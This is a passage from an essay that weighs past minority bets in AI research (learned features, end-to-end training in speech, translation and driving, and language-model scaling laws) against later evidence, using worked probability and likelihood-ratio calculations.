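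Unsupervised pretraining did much worse. This method first trained the layers on unlabelled images, with each layer learning to represent the output of the one below, and then used labels and backpropagation to adjust the whole network. For several years after 2006, much of the minority's effort went into this, and many saw it as the way to overcome the difficulty of training deep networks. Malik says that it brought little success on the benchmarks his field cared about. AlexNet didn't use it, though its designers wrote that they expected it to help. At the conference where the workshop took place, LeCun (2012) was still presenting unsupervised methods in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*. A year later, in slides surveying object recognition, LeCun (2013) listed combined unsupervised and supervised training under 2009 and 2010, and purely supervised training under 2012.

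Pretraining on unlabelled data later became central to language models, which first learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. This supports the general idea that a network can learn useful features without labels, but not the claim that deep image networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining to work. A judge in 2013 would have called pretraining a failure, while a judge today would call it partly right, so a verdict needs both a date and the exact claim being judged.

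For Hinton, the bet was also about the brain, which has so far been a good source of ideas about how to arrange a network but a poor guide to how to train it. Convolutional networks descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who took the alternation of detecting and pooling from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. One step in AlexNet, explicitly modelled on the way real neurons inhibit their neighbours, lowered the error by 1.2 points. But the learning rule that succeeded was backpropagation, not the Boltzmann machine that Hinton and Sejnowski had thought the brain must use. Peter Stratton, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that real neurons, unlike the units in deep learning, communicate in spikes whose timing carries information. Some researchers still back a closer imitation of the brain, including Izhikevich, who argues in *Spiking Manifesto*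 (2025) for networks that use spikes.

Krizhevsky and colleagues now say that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" to succeed. The dataset for an early LeCun digit reader contained 9,298 examples, while AlexNet's had about 130 times as many, each a far larger image. This explanation holds up well, but the advocates of neural networks deserve only partial credit for predicting it. LeCun had said that there was too little data, but in the 1980s the advocates expected impressive results long before such quantities existed, and the years they later spent on unsupervised methods suggest that many of them did not think more labels would be enough.

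Luck also played a part, in that the outcome depended partly on things the bet's holders neither predicted nor brought about. Li's group built the dataset, and demand for video games had funded the graphics cards. Without them, the claim about learned features would have been just as true, but showing it might have taken another decade. Luck therefore affected when the minority won more than whether it was right. The bet as a whole was partly vindicated, most strongly on learned features. This is a good reason to listen to LeCun on whether to design features by hand, but a much weaker reason to believe Hinton about how the brain learns.

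### Unreasonable or merely wrong

A doubter in 2005 had a good deal of evidence. Deep networks were hard to train, nobody could explain when training would succeed, and on the available datasets they had no clear advantage over SVMs. The comparison with SVMs was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the datasets were small. A draw on small datasets was to be expected both if networks needed much more data to pull ahead and if they would never pull ahead, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

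There was also evidence in favour of neural networks. Banks were using a convolutional network every day. Handwriting researchers had spent decades looking for good features before learned ones took over, and in language processing, statistical methods trained on large collections of text had displaced hand-written rules by about 1992. These cases arguably favoured learning in general, which includes SVMs. But in vision the SVM usually worked on features that people had designed, and the earlier cases suggested that learned features would eventually replace those too. Someone who weighed all this and gave neural networks a 20% chance of taking over computer vision within ten years would have made a reasonable estimate, though it turned out to be wrong.

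Malik was a doubter of that sort. He named a test that would change his mind and that his opponents could pass. When they passed it, he checked the remaining questions and changed his view. Rejecting a paper because it uses neural networks is harder to defend, at least if the reviewers' reasons were as Krizhevsky and colleagues report them, because doubting a method doesn't justify keeping its results from colleagues who might learn from them.

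Many doubters had not weighed the evidence. Pascal Fua, a computer vision researcher, said in an interview in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020) that when he started his doctorate, he heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He took the advice, so he knew very little about them until 2012. An outsider polling the field in 2005 would have counted him as another expert against neural networks, although he was only repeating the doubts of the people who had advised him.

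## End-to-end training: a bet that won in some fields before others

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest went straight from pixels to labels. Most AI systems of the time were pipelines of stages that engineers built or trained separately. End-to-end training means training one system from raw input to final output, so that backpropagation adjusts every part to reduce errors in the end result. Its backers bet that it would replace pipelines far beyond image labelling. It produced strong results in speech recognition and translation within two years of the contest. Researchers first tried it for driving in 1989, and the leading American robotaxis now use a modified version.

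### Two ways to turn sound into text

A traditional speech recogniser has three main parts. The acoustic model takes short slices of sound and estimates which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) they contain. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes of each word. The language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, which helps with words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there". A search program then looks for the words that maximise

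P(sound | phonemes) × P(words)

where the acoustic model supplies the first factor, the language model supplies the second, and the dictionary connects phonemes to words.

One complaint about pipelines is that errors compound. If each of three stages is right 95% of the time and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, the pipeline is right only about 86% of the time. In practice, speech recognisers reduce this problem by passing several candidates, with their probabilities, to the next stage. The other complaint is that engineers tune the parts to the wrong goal. They usually trained the acoustic model to label slices of sound, but users care about words, and a model can get better at telling two sounds apart without getting more words right.

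An end-to-end recogniser is a single network that takes in a spectrogram, which records the strength of each pitch at each moment, and outputs letters. A transcript doesn't show when in the recording each letter occurs, so the network can be trained with a method called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. For each slice of time, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank". A sequence with one letter or blank per slice is turned into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks. Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript. Suppose a recording has two slices, the correct transcript is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each slice. Three sequences reduce to "a": two a's, an a then a blank, and a blank then an a. Their total probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24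 = 0.84, and backpropagation adjusts the whole network to increase it.

Defenders of pipelines also had good arguments. A network that starts without a dictionary or any notion of a phoneme needs many more recordings. It is also harder to repair and test. If a pipeline keeps getting a name wrong, an engineer can add the missing pronunciation to the dictionary and test the dictionary separately. The middle layers of an end-to-end network have no such entries, so engineers can check only its final output.

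### Documents, speech and translation

End-to-end training succeeded first in document reading. In 1998 LeCun and three colleagues described a cheque reader with separate modules for finding the amount, cutting it into characters, recognising them and checking that they formed a valid amount. They trained the adjustable modules together to get the amount right, rather than the individual characters. On machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and left the rest to people. The previous system read 68% correctly and also got 1% wrong. The cheque reader thus combined modules with end-to-end training, a possibility that people often overlooked in later arguments about driving.

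The same method could work well in one field and poorly in another. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, Mohamed and Hinton, 2013) reported that CTC, combined with a type of network suited to sequences, already gave the best results on joined-up handwriting, but that the results of such networks in speech had "so far been disappointing".

A year later the speech results were better, but the best of them relied on parts of the old pipeline. Graves and Jaitly (2014), in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a network on the Wall Street Journal corpus, a standard collection of people reading aloud. With no prior linguistic information, it had a word error rate of 27.3%. A list of allowed words reduced this to 21.9%, and a language model, taken from the old pipeline, reduced it to 8.2%, about 70% below the original rate. *First-Pass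 Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs* (2014) points out that the network used the language model only to rescore candidates that a traditional recogniser had produced, which limited the mistakes the network could make.

Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, went further. Their system at Baidu had no phonemes and no pronunciation dictionary, and it searched for transcripts without a traditional recogniser. They compared it with published pipelines on a standard test of telephone conversations. The word error rates show how much the winner depended on the amount of training data:

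| Training data | A published pipeline | Deep Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 hours or more | 19.9% | 16.0% |

With the smaller dataset, the pipeline did much better. With about seven times as much data, it barely improved, while Deep Speech's error rate fell by more than a third. The extra data does not explain the whole gain, because the larger Deep Speech system also averaged four bigger networks. But many researchers used only the 300-hour dataset for this test, which would have given them good reason to prefer pipelines. Neural networks had been at the same disadvantage when computer vision researchers compared them with support vector machines on small collections of images.

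Deep Speech still used a separately trained language model, because the network spelled rare words as they sounded ("bostin" for "Boston"). Hannun and colleagues had at most 3 million recorded utterances but could train the language model on 220 million phrases of text. So by 2014 the bet had come true only in part, with a network replacing the acoustic model and dictionary but not the language model. Its successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), recognised both English and Mandarin with "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages", an advantage over pipelines that needed a new dictionary for each language.

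In translation, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second to write a French sentence from that list. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, the networks got 34.8 and a traditional system that translated phrase by phrase got 33.3. The new method worked best in combination with the old one, scoring 36.5 when the networks were used to choose among 1,000 candidates from the traditional system. That was close to the best previous result. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

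### Driving and the sample-complexity argument

The end-to-end bet is older in driving than in speech. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small network that steered a van using a camera and a laser range finder. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a much larger network to turn camera images into steering commands, using about 72 hours of human driving. They reported that on a typical trip the car steered itself about 98% of the time. They counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 98% means one intervention every five minutes. This was impressive for so little data, but a driverless car needs to go millions of miles between serious failures.

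Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that more data might not close this gap. Both worked at Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. They first considered how much data it takes to test a finished system. Suppose the system is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. If it fails twice as often as that, testers will see their first failure after about 1/(2ε) examples on average, and with far fewer examples they can't distinguish it from a system that meets the limit. Testing the system as a whole therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training it to take several orders of magnitude more.

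A modular design might avoid this if an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For instance, the camera system and the radar system might both have to miss a vehicle. If z₁ to z_T are the T events that must coincide, then

P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where c is a limit on how far the failures go together: once the earlier events have happened, each further event is at most c times as likely as usual. In their example there are three events, each with a probability of about one in a million, and c is 1.1. The probability of an accident is then at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, some 16 million examples without any of the three events would establish the one-in-a-million figures with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly to that standard would take about 10¹⁸ examples, which a million cars collecting ten examples a second would need 3,000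 years to gather. Each further safeguard multiplies the difference, and in this sense end-to-end systems can need exponentially more examples.

### Testing the assumptions

As with the theorems in *Perceptrons*, the mathematics is sound, but its relevance depends on whether the assumptions fit the systems people build. The most important assumption is that the detectors' failures are nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by noting that a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close and therefore easier to detect, and that a rare type of vehicle is more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but heavy rain or an overturned lorry could make several detectors fail at once. If the first detector fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and each of the other two then has a 10% chance of failing, the probability of an accident is 10⁻⁶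 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸, several billion times the figure in their example.

The assumption that the detectors fail independently is also hard to confirm with data. To check directly that the second detector still fails only once in a million times when the first has failed, testers need about a million failures of the first, which takes about 10¹² examples. Checking the third in the same way takes about 10¹⁸ examples, the number that the modular design was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can, and often should, justify independence from knowledge of how cameras and radar work, but the safety case then depends on how good that knowledge is.

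Their bound for the whole car also includes the chance of an accident when every module works properly, such as one caused by a burst tyre. They assume this chance is close to zero. That seems less convincing to me than the independence assumption, since engineers may have left out something that matters.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives a similar reason for abandoning a modular design that was easier to debug: "codifying human values was really difficult".

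The bound also doesn't require people to design the detectors by hand. Two end-to-end networks with different sensors could fail almost independently, as could a network and a separate program that checks its decisions. The argument is therefore stronger against relying on one unchecked network than against end-to-end training.

The 1/ε requirement is also less daunting at the level of safety human drivers achieve. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one per 4.8 million miles. About 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate was lower, and large fleets can drive that far. The requirement is harder to meet if engineers change the network often, because strictly speaking each new version needs its own test. In a modular system, they can at least retest the changed part thoroughly.

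Later theory partly supports the idea that end-to-end training needs more examples, but suggests the penalty is smaller. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer through a series of steps. If the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. If they show only the final answer, it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the steps are hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so an end-to-end learner needs no examples. These results concern chains of steps rather than redundant detectors, so they don't refute the 2016 bound, but they show that how much extra data end-to-end training needs, if any, depends heavily on the task.

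### Driving in 2026

Waymo started in 2009 with many specialised models and has gradually replaced them with fewer, larger ones. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design. One network combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data to locate objects quickly. A second, based on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third uses both outputs to propose a path for the car. During training, error signals flow back through the whole system, but it also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can inspect. A separate onboard program checks each proposed path.

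Waymo has also tried a purer version, a research model called EMMA that went directly from camera images to driving decisions. It handled complex scenes well but was expensive to run and poor at spatial reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

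Waymo's safety record is strong. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected from its human benchmark. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is good evidence that a hybrid can be safe, but much weaker evidence that a pure end-to-end system can't be, because Waymo also differs from its rivals in its sensors, maps and years of testing.

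Tesla relies on cameras alone and an end-to-end network. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim from July. A fleet would have a 92% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash at the human benchmark rate, and over 99% at Waymo's rate. The absence of such a crash is therefore very weak evidence that Tesla is as safe as Waymo rather than only as safe as human drivers, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders usually can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

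Wayve has bet on a single network since 2017. In September 2026 it began carrying Uber passengers in London, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that the companies had authorisation for only 15 vehicles, all with safety drivers. Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, according to Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026). Neither launch can yet show whether one company's design is safer than the other's when there is no safety driver.

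The designs may also be more similar than the companies' descriptions suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not whether it has modules. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and expects Wayve to add more parts that engineers can test separately. Wayve and Tesla put more trust in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", the argument that simple methods that make good use of more computation usually win.

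### How far a win carries over

Speech and translation resembled image labelling in that researchers could collect many labelled examples, mistakes did little harm, and a test set of a few thousand examples was enough to show which system was better. Driving also offers plenty of examples, but mistakes can kill people, and the important ones are too rare to appear in a small test. Betting on end-to-end training was right for speech by 2014 but far too early for driving in 1989. Among end-to-end approaches to driving, a modified version has the best driverless record so far.

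Suppose an investor in 2015 gave a 30% chance that a pure end-to-end system would be the first to run a large driverless taxi service. The wins in speech and translation were likely either way. If they had a 90% chance of happening in a world where a pure system came first and a 60% chance in one where it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the wins should have raised the investor's estimate from 30% to about 39%. A pure system could still overtake the hybrids. Tens of millions of driverless miles with a published crash rate near Waymo's would be far better evidence for that than any further success in speech.

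## Scaling: a bet stated in numbers

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation with much the same method. The bet on scaling grew out of the older idea that computing power matters more to AI than clever design. Unlike the earlier backers of neural networks or end-to-end training, the backers of scaling published a formula in 2020, so anyone could check their forecast against the next model.

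### From raw power to a formula

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that AI researchers were struggling mainly because their computers were far too weak. In a 1998 essay he estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, and that matching the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, would take about 100 trillion. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. Graphics cards for gamers now perform roughly that many arithmetic operations a second, so his hardware forecast was about right, but it didn't specify what program to run.

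Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft provided experimental evidence for the idea in 2001. They trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". Researchers usually tested such methods on a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill went up to a billion, and all four methods were still improving at that size. They suggested that researchers might do better to spend money on collecting text than on inventing algorithms.

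In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. This relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Better model designs moved the line down but did not make it steeper.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses much more computation overtakes these systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended two general methods, search and learning.

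Sutton's examples are good, but he chose them with hindsight. He lists no general methods that received plenty of computation and still failed, so his essay has no comparison group. He also claims only that computation wins in the long run, without giving dates or quantities, so neither he nor someone whose hand-designed system is ahead today can prove the other wrong.

### Working the 2020 law

The formula predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after "I really like". A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average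 over many tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power of model size, dataset size and computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its width or depth, made little difference within a wide range. For model size, the law is

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

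where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. It assumes that training text is plentiful. With ten times the parameters, the constant cancels and the loss changes by a factor of 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. A loss of 2.0 would fall to about 1.68. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the matching exponent for data as 0.095, so ten times the text multiplies the loss by about 0.80 if the model is large enough to benefit.

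Loss falls so slowly with model size that halving it through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the law's forecast was risky, because the loss of a much larger model could easily have strayed from the trend. OpenAI's GPT-3, released later in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and its loss was close to the trend.

### The 2022 correction

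Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to decide how to use a larger computing budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. They recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher both followed this pattern. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens.

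Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They concluded that size and text should grow together, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computation. Their fitted formula was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so its makers had put too much of their computation into size and too little into training on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computation as Gopher. Its predicted loss under the formula is 1.94, against 1.99 for Gopher, and it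 did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to the fairly small models they studied. They left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Their prediction that loss would keep falling smoothly survived, but their recommendation for how to divide a training budget lasted about two years. Stating the bet in numbers made it easier to correct. Even the corrected law is only a fit to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that different experimental conditions can give different slopes, and advises against treating any of these laws as a universal theorem.

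### From loss to abilities

People buy language models for what they can do, and a forecast of the loss isn't enough to predict that. The loss averages over all the tokens in a text, while success at a task may depend on a few difficult ones. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model with an 80% chance of getting each one right completes it 11% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance completes it 60% of the time. Over the same range, the loss on those tokens falls gradually from 0.22 to 0.05. Someone who tracks only the task's success rate may think the ability appeared suddenly.

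To connect loss with abilities, researchers have to train models and test them. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method puts models and tests on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Chinchilla scores about 111 and Gopher about 104, which fits the difference in loss, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The relation is easier to see afterwards than to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

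The scaling bet was therefore precise about loss but much less precise about the abilities a lower loss would bring. Most of the argument in the field was about those abilities.

### What researchers believed, and what they thought others believed

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers about this in May and June 2022. They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

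One statement was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, using resources that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would, the largest gap for any statement in the survey. Older ideas had clearly more support than respondents expected. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

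The word "any" makes the statement very strong. A researcher could reject it and still expect scaling to solve most problems, and 57% of respondents thought recent large models were a significant step towards AGI. The sample was also skewed, since 73% of respondents worked in academia and 58% in the United States, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. But the true level of agreement would have to be nearly three times the measured level for the average guess to be right. The respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

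This kind of mistake can reverse a judgment about who is a contrarian. In 2022, someone who doubted that scaling would be enough could easily have felt outnumbered while agreeing with five-sixths of the surveyed researchers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known doubters, recalls in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the opposing view was extremely popular and that his campaign against it nearly ended his career. He was mostly writing about scaling as a route to AGI, which the survey statement did not mention. Researchers may have split differently on that question, but he probably had more support among them than he felt he had.

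Part of the explanation may be that a view can dominate spending and attention even when few experts hold it. In the survey, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence over the field. The strong claim about scaling was still a minority bet in 2022 because few researchers accepted it, however much money companies were putting behind it.

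The size of the mistake matters to an outsider who uses the share of experts who agree as a prior. The respondents' answers (17%) give odds of about 1 to 5, while their guess (47%) gives odds of nearly 1 to 1. Using the guess therefore raises the odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than four would, although the outsider has learned nothing new about scaling.

### Scoring the sceptics

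Marcus made his case two months before the survey, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so a lower loss need not bring better understanding. He called the scaling laws mere observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He thought returns might already be diminishing, because results from DeepMind and Google showed larger models improving little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, and cited a recent contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by three to one.

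Marcus was right that some predictions on the other side were overconfident. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out that by 2022 it had not replaced a single one. Hinton's success with neural networks had not made him reliable at predicting their effect on a profession.

Marcus was also right that scaling laws are not laws of nature, but this doesn't help anyone forecast, because they could stop holding next year or last for decades. His suggestion about diminishing returns has done badly as a forecast. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. He had also listed arithmetic among the things deep learning struggled with, but by 2026 language models were solving research problems in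 mathematics.

In June 2022 Marcus made five more specific predictions. The Next Web (2022) quoted several, each beginning "In 2029, AI will not be able to". Wadhwa (2022), writing with Marcus in *Fortune*, listed all five tasks as the terms of a bet they had offered Elon Musk.

| Task | Late 2026 | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Watch films and say accurately what is going on, including conflicts and motives | Models answer many such questions about long videos, with mistakes | In doubt |
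| Read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in whole novels and discuss them well, but still invent details | In serious doubt |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | No robot can do this | Holding |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a description | AI agents write programs of this length, but not reliably without bugs | Holding only on the word "bug-free" |
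| Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Systems do this for long, research-level proofs | Failed, unless "arbitrary" means every proof |

A prediction that something will not happen by 2029 cannot be confirmed before then, though it can be refuted, so counting surviving predictions as hits in 2026 overstates the sceptic's record. The sceptic's clearest loss is in mathematics. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. reported that its system Gauss had translated a proof of the strong prime number theorem into a language that a computer can check, with mathematicians supplying an outline. The prediction about the cook looks safest, but that task depends on robots at least as much as on language models. The others depend largely on how "reliably" and "bug-free" are interpreted. Few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug, so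 a system might outperform most programmers without refuting the prediction about code.

Marcus's record on annual predictions looks much better. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The list, in *Review of past predictions*, includes forecasts that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Most supporters of scaling would have predicted the same, so these hits have a likelihood ratio close to one and don't help to decide between his view and theirs. His prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 set him apart from Musk, but not from most researchers. In the same review, he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round.

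Marcus also graded his own essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and marked most of it "still true". He wrote that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was by then selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. But Waymo's mix of learned networks and separate checks is closer to the hybrids he recommends than to one network trained on ever more data.

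### Scale or algorithms

Marcus later said the essay's key claim was that pure scaling, meaning only more data and computation for existing language-model designs, would not lead to AGI. This narrower claim holds up considerably better than the suggestion that progress was about to slow.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's published figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025. Over the same period Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 152. Most of the gain therefore came after pretraining on text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index:

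| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. A 2022 bet that larger pretraining runs alone would produce all of this progress was therefore wrong.

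Sutton's version of the bet fits this evidence well, since reinforcement learning is a general method that turns more computation into better results, and his essay had praised learning by self-play. It is less clear whether reasoning models such as o3 count as "scaled-up established techniques" in the sense of the 2022 survey. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but few people knew how to use it to make language models reason. Sutton has since voiced concerns about relying on large language models, as Marcus notes.

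Progress in pretraining has also sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small body of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. On this view, reinforcement learning would have achieved little without a strong pretrained model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used, which would help show how much of the recent fall came from scale.

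Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study with Sam McCandlish and later co-founded Anthropic with him, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so those Claude models used less than five times as much computation.

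An outside estimate supports this. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability needs about a sixth as much computation a year later. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 216. Combined with a fivefold increase in computation, it would be equivalent to using 1,080 times the computation with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that increase would come from algorithms. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 and Claude come from different companies, but algorithms would still account for most of the increase even if efficiency improved much more slowly.

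"Algorithms" includes better data as well as new designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor is about 44, which is slightly less than a doubling each year and far below sixfold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and the companies' private methods, and its largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations.

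That last difference matters because some inventions bring large gains only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10% of the effort in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. The fourfold gain needs both the technique and the large run, so it makes little sense to credit it to one or the other. Patel and Han likewise think better models contributed mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, because they kept training from breaking down or becoming impossibly slow. Researchers also need computation to find and test new methods, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

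Scaling's backers thus deserve full credit for predicting that loss would keep falling and that general methods would make good use of more computation. They deserve less for the idea that existing methods only needed to grow, since much of the improvement came from new training methods and better data. Marcus was right to ask for new ideas, but the ideas that raised scores fastest came largely from people who were also scaling, and most were new ways to train neural networks. The claim accepted by 17% of language researchers in 2022 has until the end of the century to come true, so it can't have failed yet.

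## How often minority bets fail

Neural networks, end-to-end training and scaling succeeded after their backers persisted despite widespread doubt. Judging whether such persistence is a sign of being right requires comparing these bets with minority bets that failed.

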